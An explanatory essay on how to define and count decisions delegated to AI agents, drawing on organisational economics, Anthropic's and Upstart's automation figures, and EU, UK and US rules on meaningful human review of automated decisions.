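# What counts as a decision delegated to an AI system

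## Decisions, authority and what a share measures

Companies, public bodies and private users now delegate many choices to AI agents. These are programs built on a language model that can plan a task and take actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, with little human involvement. Researchers, vendors and journalists often report the extent of this delegation as the percentage of decisions that AI systems make in a firm, a trade or a public service. That percentage depends on what its author counts as a decision and what counts as delegating one. Economists and administration scholars worked on both questions for decades before AI agents existed, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

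Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $40 kettle arrived broken. An AI agent reads the message, looks up the order and proposes a full refund. A clerk presses "approve" two seconds after the proposal appears on screen, and the agent sends the money. The shop's records attribute the decision to the clerk, but in two seconds the clerk can hardly have read the customer's message, and every fact in the proposal came from the agent. This set-up is ordinary. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, OpenAI advises developers to have agents pass high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a human. A shop can follow that advice whether or not the clerk reads the messages.

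### Numerator, denominator and weight

A decision, in the sense needed here, is the selection of one course of action from several possible ones, where the selection then takes effect. Doing nothing is one of the possible courses, so a refused refund is as much a decision as a granted one. To delegate a decision is to let someone or something else make the selection. The delegated share is then a simple fraction:

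delegated share = delegated decisions ÷ all decisions in a stated set

Anyone who computes the share of decisions delegated to an AI system has to choose which decisions count as delegated, which decisions make up the total, and whether to weight them equally, by the money at stake or by something else.

Several different figures for the delegated share can be correct for the same shop in the same month. Suppose the shop settles 1,000 refund requests in a month. The agent pays 900 of them, at $20 each, without asking anyone, and the clerk approves the agent's proposals for the other 100, at $500 each. If only the unapproved payments count as delegated, the delegated share is 90% by number and about 26% by money ($18,000 out of $68,000). If the clerk's two-second approvals also count, the share is 100% by both measures. If the denominator also includes 9,000 other choices that the staff made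 that month about prices, stock and shifts, the 900 unapproved refunds are 9% of the total by number.

Published percentages are sometimes shares of something other than decisions. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicts that by 2028 at least 80% of governments will use AI agents to automate routine decisions. Because this percentage counts governments, one that automates a single kind of parking permit adds as much to it as one that automates its whole benefits system. The prediction could therefore come true whether AI agents make a tiny share of public decisions or a very large one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with its public API, through which other firms' software uses its models. A share computed from these interactions describes the use of one company's products.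 One of the paper's main findings is that Claude Code works autonomously for longer than it used to. This is a measure of time, and converting it into a share of decisions would first require specifying how many decisions an hour of an agent's work contains.

That last problem is general, because decisions have no natural unit. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 289 US adults, opens with an imagined user whose agent has drafted a reply to a landlord, rebooked a flight, flagged a forgotten subscription and proposed a dinner recipe. She approves all four with one tap. This could count as one decision or four, and rebooking the flight alone involved choosing an airline, a date and a price.

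A high share would not by itself mean that people had lost control of anything. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not establish permanent human disempowerment, the extreme case, because humans may keep effective decision rights and the means to revise the arrangement.

### Four steps in one decision

The refund is a short process rather than a single event that belongs to either the clerk or the agent, and different parties can hold different parts of it. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divide an organisation's decision process into four steps. Initiation is generating proposals, ratification is choosing which ones to carry out, implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring and rewarding the performance of the people involved. They group initiation and implementation as "decision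 management", because organisations usually give both to the same people, and ratification and monitoring as "decision control".

They drew the distinction to explain how large companies, charities and mutual funds survive when the people who make the decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences. Their answer is that these organisations separate management from control, so that nobody has exclusive rights over both for the same decision. Small firms often combine the two, which works when one or a few people have all the relevant knowledge and also own the business.

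An AI agent bears none of the cost of a bad refund, so on this reasoning a shop has good grounds to have someone else ratify and monitor refunds. It also follows that an AI system can handle some steps of a decision but not others, which is more useful for counting delegated decisions.

| Arrangement | Initiation | Ratification | Implementation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk works alone | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk | Manager |
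| Agent proposes, clerk approves | Agent | Clerk | Agent | Manager |
| Agent pays any refund under $50 | Agent | Open to dispute: the agent, or the manager who set the $50 rule | Agent | Manager |
| AI system audits the clerk's refunds | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk | AI system |

Ratification is only part of a decision, because whoever initiates also settles what there is to ratify. Fama and Jensen's wording gives some support to the view that ratification is the whole decision, since it is the step they define as a choice. On that view, the clerk decided on the kettle. But Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, a framework for research done jointly by people and AI systems, observe that a participant who controls which options and evidence others see can shape a decision without any right of final approval. The clerk was shown only a full refund, and not a partial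 refund, a replacement kettle or a request for a photograph.

Zheng and colleagues also divide the process more finely than Fama and Jensen do. They treat authority as specific to each action, so a different participant can hold each of the rights to propose, approve, execute, redirect, stop or escalate. An AI "critic" in a team of agents, for example, may be able to spot a flaw but have no power to halt the work.

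### Formal and real authority

Two clerks can be assigned the same step and handle it very differently. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, supply the standard terms for this difference. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over what is decided. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but limited control of it in practice. Top executives may dominate the board, and they often rubber-stamp (approve without independent examination) projects from their own divisions.

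Aghion and Tirole explain the gap by who has the information. In their model a principal and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none, and at first all the projects look alike. The subordinate puts in effort and learns what every project is worth with probability *e*. The principal does the same with probability *E*, at a cost *g*(*E*) that climbs more and more steeply as *E* rises. The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth on average only a fraction of that, α*B*, where α lies above 0 and reaches 1 when their interests coincide. If the principal keeps formal authority, her expected payoff is

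*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* − *g*(*E*)

The first term covers the cases in which she has informed herself and picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposed. The second covers the cases in which she knows nothing, the subordinate knows everything, and she accepts his proposal. Accepting is rational because the proposal yields something positive on average, while doing nothing yields zero and some projects are bad enough that a blind pick would be foolish. Aghion and Tirole say that in these cases the subordinate has real authority although he has no formal authority.

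The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*. For illustration, if the principal informs herself in one case out of ten (*E* = 0.1) and the subordinate does so in nine out of ten (*e* = 0.9), the subordinate has real authority in 81% of cases. The principal has formal authority in every case, so a count of formal rights would put the delegated share at zero.

The model also explains the clerk's two-second reviews without assuming laziness. A principal who oversees too many matters has little time to learn about each, so she loses effective control and endorses many projects that are not the best for her. Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who see the annual report only when it is finished and can do little except approve it. A clerk with several hundred refund proposals in the queue is in much the same position.

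The model fits AI agents imperfectly in at least two ways. Its principal is either fully informed or knows nothing, whereas a real clerk may glance at the amount, recognise the customer's name and check no further. The principal also knows α, how well the subordinate's proposals tend to suit her, which makes it reasonable for her to accept them unexamined. A clerk in the first week with a new agent doesn't know this but may approve its proposals just as quickly.

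Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" only for cases in which the subordinate holds the formal right to decide and the principal cannot overrule him. By that standard, the kettle refund involved no delegation, and neither did the 900 small refunds if the shop's manager could have overruled the agent on any of them. Everyday usage is much looser, and some disagreements about how much people delegate to AI systems arise because speakers use the word differently.

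In an older account, *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) holds that a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets another's decision guide his behaviour, regardless of his own judgement of its merits. Simon's example is a fireman, who does not choose between a two-inch hose and an extinguisher because his officers choose for him. Simon thought that one of the most important uses of this kind of authority was to let an organisation place each decision where the most expertise is.

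Simon's test does not depend on rank. A line officer who follows the accounting department's rules on requisitions is subject to the accounting department in that matter. In the shop, the clerk nominally supervises the agent, but a clerk who would have approved the proposal regardless of its merits has accepted the agent's authority. A clerk who read the proposal, found it sound and approved it has not accepted that authority, though the shop's records would be the same in both cases.

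In a later definition, which Aghion and Tirole quote, Simon adds that a worker will generally accept a boss's choice only if it falls within a certain range, the worker's "area of acceptance". The clerk may approve the agent's choice without judging it if the price looks normal for a kettle, but begin to judge if the price is $4,000. The shop may never have written down the limits of that range, and the clerk may not be able to say what they are.

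### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded how work is divided between humans and machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the machine performs the whole task without assistance or direction. The kettle refund belongs at level 5, where the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. The levels described a range of design options, and Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously readers had taken them. A single scale also can't show that a machine does nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. Later work co-written by Sheridan therefore separately graded how far machines gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out.

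In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a five-level scale for present-day agents and name each level after the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with a single request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model and its tools the same at every level.

- An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand, for instance with search queries.
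- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and carries out the work.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle that it cannot clear alone, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a sign-off.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

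Because the agent is the same at every level, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a choice developers make, separate from the agent's capability. The approver level needs the most care when computing a share, because the user can count as an approver without having approved most of the agent's choices. In their example of this level, the agent picks the datasets, drops the articles it cannot open and asks the user to confirm the format of the report. The "user" in this scheme may even be another AI agent, whereas approval here means a human's consent to a particular action before it takes effect.

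Scales like these, including those that rate a whole task from 0 (AI not used) to 5 (autonomous), measure how people and machines divide the work, but not how attentively anyone does their part. The clerk is an approver at level 5 whether they approve after two seconds or after ten minutes with the order history. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver's role. They add that an agent that needs only a simple approval to go ahead has similar risks to one that needs none.

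People who publish or dispute a delegated share mostly rely, explicitly or implicitly, on one of four definitions. The narrowest counts an action as delegated only if no human approved it before it took effect. A broader one also counts actions that a human approved without exercising real judgement. A third attributes to humans whatever an AI system does within standing limits (the budgets, permissions and exceptions that someone set in advance), and treats the system as carrying out that person's decision. The fourth gives each outcome an influence weight between 0 and 1 for how far the AI system determined it, and adds up the weights.

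## Counting only actions that no human approved

Under the narrowest definition, the shop delegated the 900 small refunds but not the kettle refund, because the clerk approved it, however quickly.

### Why auditors can use the rule

In an approval step, the agent's software pauses before an action, shows the proposal to someone and continues only if that person consents, which leaves a record. For each action, a log needs only the time it took effect and the time, if any, when a human approved it. The action counts as delegated if the approval is missing or came after the action took effect. Two auditors working separately from the same log should get the same total without interviewing staff.

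Definitions that depend on judgement require much more information. To find out how often an agent had real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, an auditor would have to know how often the clerk was well informed before approving, which a log doesn't show. Asking the clerk helps little, because someone whose job is to read proposals has a reason to claim to have read them.

An auditor can get part of the answer from the agent's code. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score the orchestration code, which is the program that runs the AI system, for the agent's possible impact and for human oversight. They demonstrate the method with AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and a few applications. If the code that sends a shop's refunds contains no approval step, no human approved a refund through that software. If it does contain one, the auditor can check the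 log to see how often people used it.

The rule also reflects whether a person had the chance to refuse the action. Nobody saw the 900 small refunds before they went out, so nobody could have refused one. The clerk could have refused the kettle refund, and might have done so if the price had been $4,000.

The approver must be a human acting for whoever is delegating. Approval by another AI system doesn't count, so the rule excludes arrangements like the one Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes for the coding agent Codex, where a separate reviewer agent gives the final approval. The customer with the broken kettle also consented to the refund, but wasn't acting for the shop, so that consent doesn't make the refund the shop's decision.

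The rule is harder to apply to direct instructions. Someone who tells an agent to book a table for two at a named restaurant at seven o'clock has consented to that booking, even though the agent never paused for approval and the log contains no approval event. Calling this booking delegated would be odd. "Find us somewhere for dinner", by contrast, leaves nearly everything to the agent. To tell such cases apart, an auditor has to read the instructions and judge how fully they specify the action, which makes the rule less simple.

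### Anthropic's data on real agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy comes close to applying this rule to agents in everyday use. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action manually, but they can switch to automatic approval. Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

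Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as steadily growing trust, and adds that some users may just be changing the default to suit their preferences. Selection may also contribute, because someone who signed up in late September had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 before the study came out, and people who use the product that heavily may have been more willing to auto-approve from the beginning.

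These percentages are shares of sessions, but the rule requires a share of actions. In a session without full auto-approve, the user may have approved some actions by hand while others ran without approval.

Data from the public API is broader, covering thousands of customers, but less detailed, because Anthropic can't reliably link one API request to the next. Anthropic therefore analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls one at a time, which gives more weight to agents that take many small steps. A tool call is one action an agent takes through software, such as running a command or sending a message. Of these calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

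Humans were involved in 87% of calls on tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says this is likely because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give the agent more independence.

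Claude classified every tool call. It read each call together with the conversation so far and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), then estimated the complexity of the task and whether a human was involved. Privacy constraints kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, though they validated the classifications against internal data where they could. In their manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. This can happen when a conversation contains a person's message only because the agent is moderating or analysing it. The researchers therefore treat their figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

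A human "in the loop in some way" might have set the task, answered a question or corrected an earlier step without approving any action. So the 73% does not mean that people approved 73% of the actions. If no human was involved in at least 27% of calls, then no human approved those calls. Under the narrow rule, the delegated share is therefore at least 27% and could be far higher.

Even this minimum depends on the data available to Claude. An agent that appears to work alone in the API data may pass its output to a person in the customer's own software, which Anthropic cannot see. The classifications also do not separate real use from tests. Some agents in the sample ordered cryptocurrency trades, and the researchers could not determine whether the trades were executed. A simulated trade has no effect, so it arguably belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator. The data are from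 late 2025 and early 2026, and the researchers expected the patterns to shift as capabilities grew.

### A lender's count of automated loans

Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reports a commercial metric of the same kind. Upstart runs an online lending marketplace where its AI models estimate the risk of each loan, verify income and identity, and look for fraud. Its "Percentage of Loans Fully Automated" is the number of loans "originated end-to-end with no human involvement required by the Company", divided by the number of loans made in the period. The figure was 91% of 558,014 loans in the three months to June 2026, compared with 92% a year earlier.

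Upstart's *2021 Annual Report* gives a much lower percentage, 69%, for 1,314,591 loans. The percentage has since levelled off, and PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* also reports 91% for the third quarter of 2025. Upstart warns that the percentage may fluctuate with the mix of loans on offer, so a change doesn't necessarily mean that the company has automated any one kind of loan more or less.

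The filing's definition of "end-to-end" varies by product. For personal loans, it runs from the first rate request to final funding. For car loans and home equity lines of credit, it stops at approval, because some jurisdictions and outside parties require a human to act before the money moves. A car loan can therefore count as fully automated even if a person had to act before the borrower was paid. The percentage also excludes Cash Line, the company's revolving credit product, because the company does not consider a customer's later draws on an approved line to be additional automation.

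"By the Company" is the most important qualification, because the percentage doesn't account for what staff at Upstart's partner banks do with a loan. *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (Pape, 2026) reports that these banks are the lenders of record for loans on the marketplace, although Upstart plans to make its own national bank the primary originator. In Upstart's comments to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, Hoopes explains that the partner banks also choose in advance which borrowers are eligible.

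The 91% is a share of loans that were made, so it leaves out refusals, which are also decisions. Upstart reports that 19.7% of legitimate rate inquiries in the quarter turned into loans. Presumably some of the other people who inquired turned down an offer, and others never got one. Counting refusals would raise or lower the 91% depending on whether the software made more or less than that share of them without help from an employee.

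Upstart and Anthropic both record human involvement, which is broader than approval. If an Upstart employee only checks a payslip, the loan no longer counts as fully automated, even if no employee approved it. Both sets of figures therefore give a minimum for the share of items delegated, provided that no human approved an item without the company seeing it.

| Set of items | Human involvement | Lowest possible delegated share |
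|---|---|---|
| All sampled API tool calls | At most 73% | 27% |
| Tool calls on minimal-complexity tasks | At most 87% | 13% |
| Tool calls on high-complexity tasks | At most 67% | 33% |
| Upstart loans, April to June 2026 | 9% | 91% |

The 27% and the 91% are not comparable measures of how much people rely on AI, because a tool call may only open a file, while a loan commits thousands of dollars.

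### Review after the action

People often check an agent's work after it has acted. When a coding agent edits a file, the file changes immediately, but the edit reaches the software's users only when someone releases the new version, and a programmer may read and test the code before then. An auditor who counts edits would record an unapproved decision by the agent, while one who counts releases would record a release that a human approved.

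Defenders of the rule can reply that this is a reason to specify the effect, and that a log can record either event. An auditor concerned about harm to customers should count releases, and one who wants to know who wrote the software should count edits. This works as long as one log covers both events, but Anthropic's sample often includes the edit without the release, and Upstart's percentage covers the company's part of a loan but not the bank's.

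An estimated 0.8% of the agents' tool calls were irreversible, so critics might also object that it is too harsh to treat the unapproved ones as outside human control. But people have to notice a mistake before they can undo it, and the estimate doesn't cover how often they checked.

Reversing an action is also a separate decision from taking it. Suppose the shop's manager discovers a week later that the agent refunded a kettle the customer never bought, and recovers the money. The agent still made the decision to pay the refund. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the manager monitored the refund but did not ratify it. If late review counted as approval, the delegated share could also change after the fact, since a refund counted as delegated on Monday might stop counting when the manager reviewed it on Friday.

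### Watching and interrupting

The rule faces its most serious challenge when users approve nothing in advance but watch the agent and step in if something goes wrong. According to Osmani, software engineers usually work in a similar way, handing over a bounded task and staying nearby so they can interrupt. The narrow rule counts everything the agent does in such a session as delegated, just as it would if the user had left.

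Anthropic found signs that experienced users of Claude Code keep some control by interrupting it. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The more experienced users also auto-approved more, so the researchers conclude that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and intervening when needed. They argue that effective oversight requires being in a position to intervene when it matters, and that legally requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

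Anthropic sells the product and would benefit from a rule that required fewer approvals, but the practical point is hard to dismiss. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Approving every action would take up much of that time, and a user who has to approve hundreds of trivial edits may review an important one less carefully.

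The interruption figures are weaker evidence of control than they appear. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, and the most common, at 32%, was users supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, and 7% because the user had received enough help to go on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to add context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. The researchers also note that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

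A low rate of interruption also doesn't show that users have stopped paying attention, because people interrupt less when there is less to correct. Anthropic found that among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled.

Claude also stops on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic considers these stops an important kind of oversight. In 35% of them, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation before acting. Under the rule, a user who picks an approach has made that decision, and one who confirms an action has approved it, but neither has approved the dozens of edits that may follow. Claude chose when to ask in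 these cases, so it partly determined which decisions reached a human.

Defenders of the narrow rule have a good reply to the case for watching, which is that an approved action needs a human to do something and an uninterrupted one doesn't. When the clerk goes to lunch, refunds wait in a shop that requires approval but go out in a shop that relies on interruption.

A log does not show whether a user watched a turn and was content with it or was not watching at all. Around 91% of experienced users' turns pass without interruption, and the researchers do not know what fraction of these anyone watched. Counting the watched turns as human decisions would require guessing who was paying attention, which the rule is meant to avoid.

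Timing also affects whether a user can correct a mistake. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and an agent can take several actions in that time. A user who sees a bad edit can stop Claude and restore the file, but a user who sees a bad email go out can only prevent the next one. Anthropic observes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test, compare and review the output before they release it. It adds that the move from approving actions to monitoring them may be slower or look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

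A delay would partly solve this problem. The shop's agent could announce each refund and wait ten minutes before paying, to give the clerk time to object. The log would then show that a human had a chance to stop every payment, though not whether anyone was looking. An auditor could report these refunds as a separate category, "unapproved but open to objection", which seems better than simply counting or excluding them. The auditor could do the same for Claude Code by reporting interruptions alongside the unapproved share.

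The narrow rule is easy to manipulate, however. Suppose the shop's manager wants a lower figure and requires the clerk to approve all 1,000 refunds instead of only the largest 100. The delegated share falls from 90% to zero, but if the clerk approves everything the agent proposes, every customer still gets the same refund. The public would learn very little from that zero about who is deciding on the refunds, even if the rule was only meant to give a minimum, as its defenders can say.

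## Counting approvals given without independent judgement

The number of delegated decisions is no longer zero if an approval must involve some judgement to count as a human decision. Under this broader definition of delegation, an action is delegated if nobody approved it or if someone approved it without independent judgement.

The calculation needs one extra quantity, the examination rate *q*. This is the share of approvals in which the human really examined the proposal. If *U* is the number of actions that nobody approved, *A* the number that somebody approved and *N* the number of decisions in the set, then

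delegated share = (*U* + (1 − *q*) × *A*) ÷ *N*

In the shop's original arrangement, the agent pays 900 refunds alone and the clerk approves 100. If the clerk examines one in five of those 100, the delegated share is (900 + 80) ÷ 1,000, or 98%. The manager then makes the clerk approve all 1,000 refunds. With ten times as many to approve, the clerk examines one in twenty, and the delegated share falls to 95%. Under the narrow rule, the same policy change took the share from 90% to zero. The three-point fall matches the actual change in the shop, where a person examined 50 refunds instead of 20.

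The case for this definition starts from the purpose of an approval step. A shop pays a clerk to approve refunds because the clerk might notice that a customer never bought the item. If the clerk approves whatever appears on the screen, a stricter agent would change many refunds, while another equally inattentive clerk would change none. The agent then has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, and a count that attributes those refunds to the clerk records only who held the formal right. The clerk also can't explain why the shop refused a refund, except by repeating the agent's reasons without having assessed them.

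A decision is still delegated when the person approving it has good reason to trust the agent. Suppose the clerk checked 200 of the agent's proposals last month, found no errors and now approves without reading. The clerk has made a sensible judgement about the agent without judging what to do about the kettle. The definition doesn't imply that delegating is unwise.

Partial attention is harder to classify. A clerk who checks only that the price looks normal for a kettle has examined something, so the definition must set how much checking is enough. Legislators, judges and regulators have done the most work on that threshold, because a firm may be able to escape legal duties by putting a person at the end of an automated process. Their rules cover decisions with serious effects on people, such as those about loans and jobs. The kettle refund would fall outside these rules, but an auditor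 can still use their tests of human involvement.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

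Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". The word "solely" is a weak point because, read literally, it would exclude a decision that an employee approved with a single click.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union made one version of this escape much harder. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates the probability that a consumer will repay a loan and sends this score to lenders. A lender turned down a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to reveal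 which factors it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act on her complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

For Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the term broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that software produced the score. On the effects, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. They concluded that calculating the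 score is itself a decision under Article 22 where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, so that it plays a determining role in granting credit.

They also explained that a narrower reading would leave a gap. If the score were merely preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to give OQ meaningful information about the logic behind it. The bank might have that duty, but it generally wouldn't have the information. Splitting the process between two companies would leave the applicant with a right that neither company was both obliged and able to satisfy.

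The CJEU located the decision at an earlier point in the process, where no human was involved, so it did not have to settle how closely a bank employee must review a file. In Fama and Jensen's terms, it found a decision in the initiation step, although the bank still ratified the result.

This method needs only records of scores and outcomes, but it can misclassify careful lenders. If the scores are accurate, a bank whose staff study every file may still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The Wiesbaden court's finding also concerned only low scores. A high score may leave the bank with a real choice, in which case an auditor might count most refusals as delegated but far fewer of the loans granted. Treating scores as decisions also changes the denominator, since three banks may rely on one score to refuse the same person.

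The judgment sets no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, ask what the phrase means in practice and which features of a lender's process would show it. "Almost all cases" is clearly enough, but the judgment doesn't settle whether 70% of cases would be.

The European Commission's digital omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would let firms rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The proposal kept the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so it would let firms automate more decisions without changing the test for what counts as automated.

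### Human involvement in UK and Californian law

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote Article 22 of the UK GDPR to deal with token approval directly. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated unless a human was meaningfully involved in making it, so the law can treat a decision as solely automated even if a person took part.

The Act leaves much of the definition of "meaningful human involvement" to later rules. *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*, which contains the change, lets a government minister specify cases that do or do not count as such involvement. According to a guide to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* on a Northern Irish business-advice site, most of the Act's key data protection provisions were in force by February 2026. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, reported that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection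 regulator, intended to publish updated guidance that spring.

LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, holds that token review is not enough and that reviewers should be competent and act in good time. It also distinguishes review that determines whether a decision was solely automated from review that meets a legal duty, such as reconsidering a contested decision. Only review before a decision takes effect affects the delegated share.

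California's regulator spelled out its test in more detail. Its rules, made under the California Consumer Privacy Act, apply to technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or "substantially replace", human decision-making. Substantial replacement means using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. As Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition, human involvement requires a reviewer to

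- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision,
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), was broader and used a spreadsheet to illustrate its boundary. If a business used the spreadsheet to run a statistical analysis of what its best managers have in common, then promoted the junior employees who share those traits, the agency classed this as replacing human decision-making. If a manager used it to add up colleagues' evaluation scores and then decided whom to promote, the agency did not class this as automated decision-making. Both examples use the same software, but they differ in who turns the result into a choice.

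The draft also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it changed "facilitate" to "replace" to focus on a higher-risk use and to make the rules simpler for businesses to implement. It also dropped the spreadsheet examples and kept the option of revisiting the definition. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, the full package of rules received final approval in September 2025 and was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

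### Assistance and influence in Colorado and New York

Colorado's legislature uses a test that depends mainly on how much the machine affects the decision, rather than how well a human reviews it. Its 2024 AI law covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and health care, but it never took effect. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, recount that after sustained opposition from industry, X.AI sued in April 2026 to block the law, and the federal government moved to join the case. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026.

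The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers a system if it is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The system's output must both be more than a minimal factor in the decision and affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

The statute also defines "meaningful human review", but as a remedy that a person can request after an adverse outcome, to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

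The law applies from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May 2026 that X.AI's lawsuit could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*). On 6 October 2026, the state's attorney general published draft rules for recognising material influence. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the rules presume material influence if an output concerns the person affected, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". A firm can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

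New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits and public transparency for automated systems that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making" in hiring and other employment decisions. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, quotes this wording in its *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025). "Assist" could cover a system whose user always makes the final choice, but "substantially" lets an employer argue that its system assists only a little.

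### The conditions for a real review

These texts set much the same conditions for a reviewer, who needs authority to change the result, competence to interpret the machine's output, and information beyond the machine's own recommendation. Both California's definition of involvement and Colorado's definition of review include authority and competence. Colorado's is stricter about information because it requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence. For a refund, the reviewer would have to consider the customer's message and photographs, not just the agent's summary of them.

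Time is the least developed condition. Some commenters urged the California Privacy Protection Agency to require that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B*, a table of comments and responses, that its rule already requires reviewers to analyse the output, which includes devoting the necessary time and resources. On that reading, a two-second approval of a complicated case fails the test, even though the rule sets no minimum time.

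An auditor can check a reviewer's authority and training from job descriptions and software permissions, but it is much harder to establish whether the reviewer used them in a particular case. The clerk in the shop may have full power to refuse a refund, a week's training and the order history one click away, and still approve it in two seconds. If the test considered only the reviewer's capacity, the manager could remove all 1,000 refunds from the count by training the clerk, even if the clerk went on approving them in the same way.

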